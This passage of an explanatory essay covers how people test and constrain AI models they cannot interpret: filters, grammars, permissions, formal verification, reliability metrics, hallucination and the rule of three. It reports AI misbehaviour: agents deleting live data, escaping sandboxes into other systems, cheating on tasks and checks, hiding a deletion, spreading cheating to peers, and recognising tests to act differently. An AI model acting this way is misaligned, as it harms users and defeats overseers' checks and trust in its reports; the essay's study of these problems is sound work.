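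Operators can put several filters in a row. If each misses one harmful request in a hundred, and their failures are independent, two together miss one in ten thousand. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that multiplying the rates is valid only under that condition. Two filters trained on similar examples will probably miss similar requests, and in the worst case the second adds nothing.

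A filter that checks only text requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Some developers instead use a linear probe, like the one Google DeepMind tested for detecting harmful intent. A probe requires access to the model's activations, but developers don't need to be able to explain them.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding limits which tokens the software can draw. The operator writes a grammar, a set of rules that define a well-formed output. Before each draw, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a well-formed output and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, those other tokens have a probability of exactly zero.

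Suppose an airline lets its assistant issue refunds with a command, and the grammar is:

- command → "refund " amount end
- amount → digit, or digit digit

A digit is any of 0 to 9. The text so far is "refund ", and for simplicity the model's vocabulary has only four tokens that could come next. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities change like this:

| Next token | Score | Probability without the grammar | Allowed? | Probability with the grammar |
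|---|---|---|---|---|
| "500" | 3 | 64% | no | 0% |
| "40" | 2 | 24% | yes | 73% |
| "25" | 1 | 9% | yes | 27% |
| "Sorry" | 0 | 3% | no | 0% |

After "40" the grammar allows only the end of the command, so the model cannot add another digit to make 400. No request can produce a refund command for more than 99, however it is worded. The operator needs access to the token scores but doesn't need to know how the model computed them.

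The guarantee covers only the form of the output. The assistant can still refund 40 to the wrong customer, or issue ten refunds of 99 that add up to 990. In the example, the model's most probable token was "500", and the grammar forced it to pick another, which may be no more correct. The grammar also excludes "Sorry", so the assistant cannot say that it lacks the information to decide. A better grammar would include a way to decline.

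Grammars work well for commands, forms and program code, where people can write down exactly what is well formed, but nobody has a grammar that generates all good medical advice and no bad advice.

### Limits on tools and permissions

The software that carries out an agent's requests can also reject them. If the agent's database account has read-only permission, the database will reject any command the model generates to delete data. The airline's payment server can cap payouts at 200 per booking, however many commands it receives. Operators can also run an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to other systems, or require a person to approve certain actions.

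Replit adopted limits of this kind after the deletion, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, a change that did not require understanding the model's weights. An agent that works only on the development copy can still make the same mistake, but the customer's live data survives.

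These hard limits can fail. The operator may give the agent too many permissions, as in Lemkin's case, or the agent may do harm with a permitted action, such as sending a rude email. A person who has to approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. The software that enforces the limits may also have a flaw that an agent can exploit. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that was meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems.

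Restricting an agent's permissions also prevents useful actions. An agent that cannot send emails will never send a wrong one, but it also cannot send the ones its user needs. Each added permission makes the agent more useful, so there is constant commercial pressure to grant more.

The fourth step is false if read strictly, because people can and do constrain models they don't understand, and the constraints with the firmest guarantees don't use the model's internals. A payment server can enforce its limit because it can detect a payment over 200, but no program can reliably detect bad legal advice or subtle flattery. For those, an operator has only training, instructions and imperfect filters. The same is true of bad medical advice, the OECD's example of harm from a model that only answers questions.

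### Proving that a network has a property

Formal verification offers a different kind of guarantee. Instead of testing a system on samples, people prove mathematically that it has some property for every input in a given set. For a network f, a provable statement has the form

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) is in the set Y

The single unit from earlier outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). If X is the set of all pairs of inputs between 0 and 1, and Y is the set of numbers from 0 to 1, then every input in X gives an output in Y. The two inputs add up to at most 2, so subtracting 1 leaves at most 1, and the function never outputs a negative number. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, and anyone who has the unit's exact weights can check it without knowing what the unit is for.

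Proofs get harder with more units because the combinations of active and inactive units multiply. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that avoids checking most of these combinations. It splits the problem into active and inactive cases only for units that repeatedly cause trouble. In the paper's experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

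Katz and colleagues tested their verification program on 45 small networks from a prototype system for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 units and took in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. For one network, they proved that the advice is always a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, which took more than five hours. Another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, held for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. A related property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score under similar conditions, failed on 35 networks. The program found a violating input for each, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable.

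Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here, a solution is an input that breaks the property, and a computer can check it by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows of such a method.

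*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test problems that helps show why verification is difficult. Each network in the set is built from a logical formula containing up to 100 statements, each either true or false. The network can give a certain output if, and only if, some combination of true and false satisfies the formula. A program that could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly work out whether any such formula can be satisfied. This result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify.

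Verification has advanced considerably since 2017. The largest network in the 2026 competition, which recognises images, has 138 million weights. The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within the time limits, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. PaLM, which the OECD surveyed in 2023, is almost 4,000 times as large as that network. Transformers are also hard to verify for reasons other than size, so one set of problems uses image transformers that were deliberately kept shallow and narrow, with 68,000 to 76,000 weights.

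The properties are also modest. A typical one is that an image keeps its label if each colour value changes by a tiny amount, so the proof covers only that image and slight variations of it. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to make such proofs possible. It labelled 84% of test images correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66% of them that no change of up to 2/255 per colour value would lead to a wrong label.

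Many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a case very close to the boundary can come out differently on a real machine. Verifiers also have bugs. The competition's organisers counted 955 answers from one early-stage program that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

### Why "harmful" is hard to prove anything about

Even with unlimited computing power, a developer would still need to write down the set Y. For the aircraft, Y is a list of permitted turns. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, someone would have to define harmful advice mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues, who support formal methods, explain why this is difficult. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world that are not in the text, such as the reader's health. A developer could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful,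 but would then need a reliable way to determine what the model believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

One set of problems in the 2026 competition comes as close to this as current methods allow. The designers of the set used a language model to turn sentences, including questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, into lists of 30 numbers. They generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contained them all. The task is to prove that a classifier with about 4,000 weights gives every point in the box the same label. A proof would be useful for a filter, but a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the much larger model that produced the 30 numbers.

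### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to get round part of this problem by checking what an AI system does instead of how it works inside. Their case against relying on tests is that a tester can always miss something. Developers tested ChatGPT for months, they write, and users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They propose systems with three parts:

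- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't

Suppose an AI system plans routes for a warehouse robot. The world model describes how the robot and the people around it can move, and the specification requires the robot to stay at least a metre from anyone. The verifier checks each plan, and the robot carries out only plans that pass. The planner can be completely opaque, because the proof doesn't depend on how it came up with the plan.

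The proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that allows for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, that is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for long plans unless the world model is extremely accurate.

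Hatfield-Dodds makes two main objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The first is that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. This is true for proofs that cover the weights, but it is a weak objection to a verifier that checks only the robot's plan. The second is that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. One example in the talk is another paper's proposal that DNA-making machines should make only sequences that come with a proof of safety for humans. Biologists are nowhere near able to write the world model this would need, because they don't yet know what much of human DNA does.

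*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, concedes that the guarantees cover only a model of the world. It argues that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, a model that predicts only that the temperature will be below 50 degrees can still support a proof that a machine won't overheat. The paper also argues that there is a middle ground between complete certainty and mere estimates, since a proof can establish that the probability of a failure is at most 1%. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events as they happen and switch to a simpler, safer controller when the predictions are wrong.

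This is a good answer for the warehouse, where a vague model still allows plenty of useful plans. It is less convincing for chatbots and DNA. The vague model "any unfamiliar sequence may be dangerous" is never wrong, but a machine that followed it would refuse most new research. For medical advice, a model cautious enough to be safe would probably forbid answering nearly everything a patient might ask.

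The reply also relies on AI to make the mathematical work much faster, though faster proofs would not settle how to define harm. The 2026 competition offers some support for the expected speedup. Vibecheck, a program that two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

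Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this line of work through a programme that Dalrymple led. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, now lists as cancelled the part that was to develop a general-purpose way of working with safeguarded AI. In an interview published in November 2025, the programme's leadership instead described a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance, including the verification of software and hardware (ARIA, 2025). According to a later ARIA update, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The change moves the work towards fields where engineers can often specify exactly what a program or chip must never do, but it doesn't show that the original idea was unworkable.

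## What reliability means and how it is measured

The fifth and last step of the argument drawn from the OECD's claim is that nobody can show that generative models are reliable. Engineers use "reliable" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, and much of what they mean by it can be measured without looking at a model's weights.

### The engineering definition

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. A manufacturer might claim that a pump has a 99% chance of running for a year in clean water below 40°C. A pump that breaks after a week in salt water doesn't disprove this claim, because the claim only covers clean water.

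Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. For AI systems, the evidence goes out of date quickly. If an operator changes the model, the prompt or a tool, earlier results may no longer hold, and the operator has to retest whatever the change affects.

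Suppose two airline assistants each handle 90% of requests correctly. The first fails on all group bookings, which make up a tenth of requests, and gets everything else right. The second fails at random. They have the same accuracy, or share of correct results. But the airline can send group bookings to its staff and rely on the first assistant for the rest, while it can't tell which of the second assistant's answers need checking.

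Capability is what a model can do on its better attempts, so one success in ten tries may be enough to demonstrate it. Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change, and it is only one part of reliability. An assistant that gives the same wrong answer however a customer phrases the question is robust in that respect but unreliable.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why the engineering definition is hard to apply to agents. It isn't always clear what counts as a failure, for example when an agent pays the right refund but skips the identity check. Nobody can list all the requests, web pages and tools that an agent will meet, so there is no fixed set of demands over which to calculate a probability. The conditions also change as people update the software around the agent. The paper therefore measures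 several aspects of an agent's behaviour instead of a single probability of failure.

Pan and colleagues propose rules for what counts as failure in a generative model. Under these rules, a system succeeds if it detects that it lacks information and asks a person for help, but fails if it reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning. Evaluators can apply the first rule fairly easily. The second is harder to apply because models are opaque, and a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer.

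### Twelve measures of an agent's behaviour

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power handle reliability, and took from them four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again. The main measure is outcome consistency:

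C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

Unlike accuracy, this measure distinguishes the two airline assistants. The one that fails only on group bookings scores 1, and the one that fails at random scores 0.64. But the score can fall when an agent improves. An agent whose success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50% drops from 0.64 to 0, though most users would prefer the improved version. The score also comes out too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task will average 0.2 instead of 0.

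Other consistency measures compare the kinds of action an agent takes in different runs, the order of those actions, and the time and money it uses. The score for time and money is exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. If the standard deviation is on average half the mean, the score is about 0.61.

For robustness, the researchers run the tasks again under changed conditions and calculate

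R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy, 1)

The ratio R is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal conditions. The changes are tools that break, data that arrives in a different format, and requests in different words. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75. An agent that gets 40% right in both conditions scores 1, while one that falls from 90% to 81% scores only 0.9, even though the second agent succeeds about twice as often.

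Predictability here means how well the agent's own stated confidence matches its results, which is a different matter from how well people can forecast its behaviour. One measure, calibration, checks whether tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Another, discrimination, checks whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The third is the Brier score, which covers both:

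P = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cₜ − yₜ)²

Here cₜ is the stated confidence, and yₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that gets seven out of ten tasks right and always states 70% confidence has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.79, but its stated confidence doesn't show a user which three answers to check. A second agent also gets seven right, but states 95% confidence for those and 30% for the three it got wrong. Its calibration is worse, at about 0.88, but its Brier score is better, at 0.97, and a user can catch every mistake by checking the low-confidence answers.

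The safety score is

S = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A violation is a breach of a set rule, such as changing a booking without permission, and its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, because averaging can hide rare disasters. The safety score has some of the same weakness, since an agent that commits a violation of severity 1 in one task out of a hundred still gets 0.99.

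### What the tests of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves searching the web and handling files, and on 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in a simulation called τ-bench. The other 24 were left out because other researchers had found errors in them.

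The researchers ran each task five times, with the temperature set to 0 where the model allowed it. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the data format. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used another AI model to look for violations.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

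Outcome consistency was low in every model, so agents often failed at a task they had solved in another run. They tended to pick the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task.

Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Surprisingly, several did much worse when the same request was reworded, mainly on GAIA. The researchers think rewording mattered less in the airline simulation because it allows only a narrow set of sensible actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the request can lead the agent to start a completely different web search, and the mistake then grows.

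Recent models, Claude in particular, were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but they did not reliably get better at identifying which tasks they had failed. For most models on the airline tasks, checking the least confident answers first would have worked about as well as checking answers at random. Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were mild. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

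The overall result depends partly on what the researchers chose to measure. Under the engineering definition, an agent that used to complete half of its tasks and now completes 90% has become much more reliable. The robustness ratio removes that improvement by design, and two of the three robustness measures were already close to their maximum, so they had little room to rise. A fairer reading is that agents fail less often than before, but their remaining failures are nearly as erratic. That erratic pattern still matters a great deal to anyone who must decide which results to check. The study also covers only two sets of tasks, each with one software setup.

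Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent. But current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and testers keep making the tasks harder as agents improve, so accuracy gains can't be counted on to remove inconsistency. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool is not much use if it produces the same ideas every time.

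### Repeated attempts and long tasks

Even a small failure rate makes at least one failure likely when an agent repeats a task enough times. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its probability of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The probability that at least one of the eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%. The first number matters more to a company that needs the task done correctly every day, because the second shows only that the agent is capable of doing it.

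Small error rates also compound within a long task. A process of 100 independent steps, each 99% reliable, has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of finishing without error.

These results depend heavily on attempts and steps being independent. If an agent averages 90% because it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, it will succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks, not 43%. In the 100-step process, if each step succeeds in 99% of runs, the share of runs without errors can be anywhere from 0%, if every run contains exactly one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs.

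In real agents, what happens at one step can affect later steps, so runs may succeed more or less often than independence would predict. An agent that misreads a booking at step 3 may get the next twenty steps wrong as well, which concentrates errors in fewer runs. An agent may also repair its mistakes. If it repairs half of them, each step is in effect 99.5% reliable, and it completes about 61% of runs. The failure rate can also rise as a run goes on. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat became erratic in long conversations soon after its launch in 2023, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations.

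When errors coincide, a chain of steps is more reliable than the simple calculation predicts, but a system of checks is less reliable. An agent that checks another's work adds little if both overlook the same errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together.

Agents can also pick up failures from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could pass an automated check by cheating instead of doing the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. If the agents had failed independently, the two figures would have been about the same.

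### Why language models state falsehoods

Reliability measures show how often and how erratically a model fails, but not why. The OECD's argument suggests that opacity is the cause. But one of the best-known faults has an explanation that doesn't involve the model's internal workings.

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such errors to the statistics of pre-training and to the way people score tests of language models.

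The first part of their case is that generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training data and half are random false ones. Anybody can use a language model to take this test by accepting each statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

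err ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false and c is the share of test items that it classifies wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for instance, has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the accepted statements together and the probability that they have in the training data. If a model classifies 10% of the items wrongly and the other terms are tiny, then nearly 20% of what it generates will be false.

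The proof starts with the false statements that the model accepts. Each makes up 1/|E| of the false items, and the model generates it with a probability higher than that, so the model must generate false statements at least as often as it accepts them. If the model wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training data, and δ is close to zero, then about 10% of its output must also consist of rejected statements. Rejected valid statements can make up only a small share of the output, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of that 10% is false.

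Pre-training tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss, and gradient descent tends to find such simple improvements. Training a model to predict text well therefore also pushes it towards errors.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many errors a model will make on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear exactly once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models rarely get it wrong.

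Some errors have other causes. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 returned two or three in ten trials, though the word contains one. The letters follow an obvious pattern, but the model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of separate letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word in its working and got the right answer. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data. The theorem does not cover these errors because it assumes that the data contain no falsehoods.

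Fine-tuning and feedback could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly gets 0.1 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it admits it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers this way. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

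As a remedy, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer that is correct with probability c then earns c − 9(1 − c) points on average, which is above zero only if c is more than 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also be a poor model of human text, with a large δ, as the theorem implies.

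The part of this explanation about pre-training is better supported than the part about test scores. It is a theorem, although it rests on simplified assumptions. *Innovation* (2026), a later theory paper, points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala has no real notion of truth. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 theorem avoids this by defining errors separately. The part about test scores is a plausible argument about incentives, but Kalai and colleagues do not test whether different scoring would produce more honest models.

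Still, the theorem doesn't depend on attention, neurons or weights, so it would also apply to a model that people understood completely. Opacity helps explain why people have trouble predicting which statements will be false, but not why models produce false statements. A user can't tell from a 20% error rate for birthdays whether a particular birthday is right. It would help to know more about mechanisms such as the one Lindsey and colleagues found, in which a familiar name can switch off a model's tendency to decline a question.

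Other failures also come partly from causes unrelated to what the model's weights mean. Replit's agent was able to delete a live database because somebody had given it permission, and some of the variation between identical runs comes from rounding. Opacity matters more for sensitivity to wording, because people usually can't predict which rewording will make an agent fail.

### How often agents cheat

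If developers could do nothing about a fault they don't fully understand, similar models would probably have it to a similar degree. Cheating is a useful test of this because nobody can fully explain how it arises inside a model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios.

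*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Faisal also lists results for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
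| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, yet no developer in the table can explain most of what its models do, so opacity alone does not determine how often a model cheats. The drop in cheating from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that a developer can reduce it from one model to the next, but the figures don't show what Anthropic changed or whether it was trying to reduce cheating. The figures are also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

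Newer models can behave worse than older ones. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, attacked forbidden targets more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Counts of misbehaviour can also be too low. AISI treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds because the AI model used to detect cheating may miss some cases. Rates of misbehaviour can also change when agents work together. Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

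An experiment that changed only the instructions gives better evidence that people can reduce cheating without understanding it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, each with three prompts, and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the usual score greatly overstated their capability. The other two prompts prohibited cheating, and the stricter one also listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. As the prompts became stricter, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

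Even so, eight models passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test. The instructions led four models to cheat more. An operator who knew only the average result would have expected the instructions to reduce cheating in those models too.

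## What testing can show when the inner working is unknown

Anyone who can send requests to a model can test it, even without understanding its weights. Without that understanding, people can show that the model is reliable only as far as test results can prove it. When a model fails often, a modest number of runs is enough to measure how often. Kouremetis, for example, found that models cheated in a third of about 500 runs with the ordinary prompt. Showing that a model almost never fails is much harder, because the evidence is mostly tests in which nothing went wrong.

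### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a charity has an agent that can read its donor records, and testers send it 10,000 requests without getting it to leak anything. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on evaluating AI systems, uses this example to separate four claims that people easily confuse: the testers saw no leak, the agent passed the tests, it will not leak in real use, and it cannot leak. Statistics can partly support the claim about real use. Only a hard limit, such as a database account with no access to donors' details, can support the last claim.

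Let p be the probability that the agent fails on a request. If the requests are independent, the probability that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

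Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the charity can be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than 3 requests in 10,000. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were higher, 10,000 tests would turn up a failure at least 95% of the time.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so the testers need about 47,000 tests in total with no further failure.

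Even with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would fail 10,000 times a day. This may be acceptable if a failure is a clumsy sentence, but not if it is a working recipe for a nerve agent. To show that the service fails less than once a day on average, testers would need 300 million tests without a failure, and a person or program would have to judge every answer.

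### What engineers found in 1993

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. Aviation regulators want the chance of a catastrophic failure in a critical system to be below about one in a billion per hour of flight. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand computers running continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could avoid testing on this scale.

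They also rejected a popular way around it, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the computer takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But showing that failures are independent at that level takes as much testing as showing the reliability directly, and often they aren't independent. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students separately write 27 versions of a program. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

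Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the subject from another direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asking how far ahead a clean record allows people to predict. Suppose somebody starts with no view about which failure rates are more likely, and a system then runs for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

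t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99% chance of getting through the next 10 hours but only a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. A failure-free record therefore justifies high confidence only about much shorter periods. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar systems, but did not think it could justify the same confidence about longer periods.

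These results are about programs that people wrote and could read, so the difficulty exists even when the code is readable. Opacity makes it worse, because an engineer who doubts the tests of an ordinary program can also inspect the code, while interpretability research can so far add only partial evidence to the tests of a language model.

### When clean tests stop counting

The rule of three applies only if the test requests resemble those that users will send. Suppose one in a hundred requests to an airline's assistant is about a group booking and the tests contain none. The assistant could then pass 30,000 tests and still fail on every group booking, for an overall failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. A developer can reduce this problem by drawing tests from past conversations, but people find new uses for a more capable model, and attackers look for requests that the developer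 did not think of.

A test result also applies only while the system stays the same, and most AI products change often. A company that updates its assistant every week and wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 each time needs over 1.5 million tests a year without a failure. Some agents change themselves by storing what they have learned from earlier tasks. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change to such a system like a repair to a machine, after which engineers have to test the machine again.

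The limit on the failure rate also depends on the tests being independent. If the 30,000 tests are 300 requests, each in 100 different wordings, they may provide little more evidence than 300 tests, and the limit is then 1% rather than 0.01%. Real failures can cluster too. An average of 10,000 a day is compatible with 3.65 million on one day and none for the rest of the year. A single bad update can cause this kind of clustering, as when GPT-4o began flattering users everywhere in April 2025.

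Finally, testers have to notice the failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard this can be. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems in three incidents during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but in August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, including one with a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and no further incident of similar severity turned up.

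Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of the internet access that such an incident needs, so they were not tests of whether a model would misuse it. Dividing the four runs with incidents by all 481 million therefore does not give a valid rate for such incidents.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because its output depends on its input and the text of a test can differ from the text of real use in ways the model has learned to detect. For instance, the test scenario may be unusually tidy, or the company in it may have no history. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", a term that implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

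Researchers from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, measured how well models can tell when they are being tested, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well as humans, particularly on transcripts of agents at work, but tended to overestimate how likely they were to be in a test. If this bias led a model to treat all of its real work as a test, it would behave the same way in both, and its test results would still be a fair guide.

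Later models seem to be better at recognizing when they are being tested. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles figures from other sources, gives a detection rate of 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22% for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1. It also reports that Apollo could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that testing models before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. They warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

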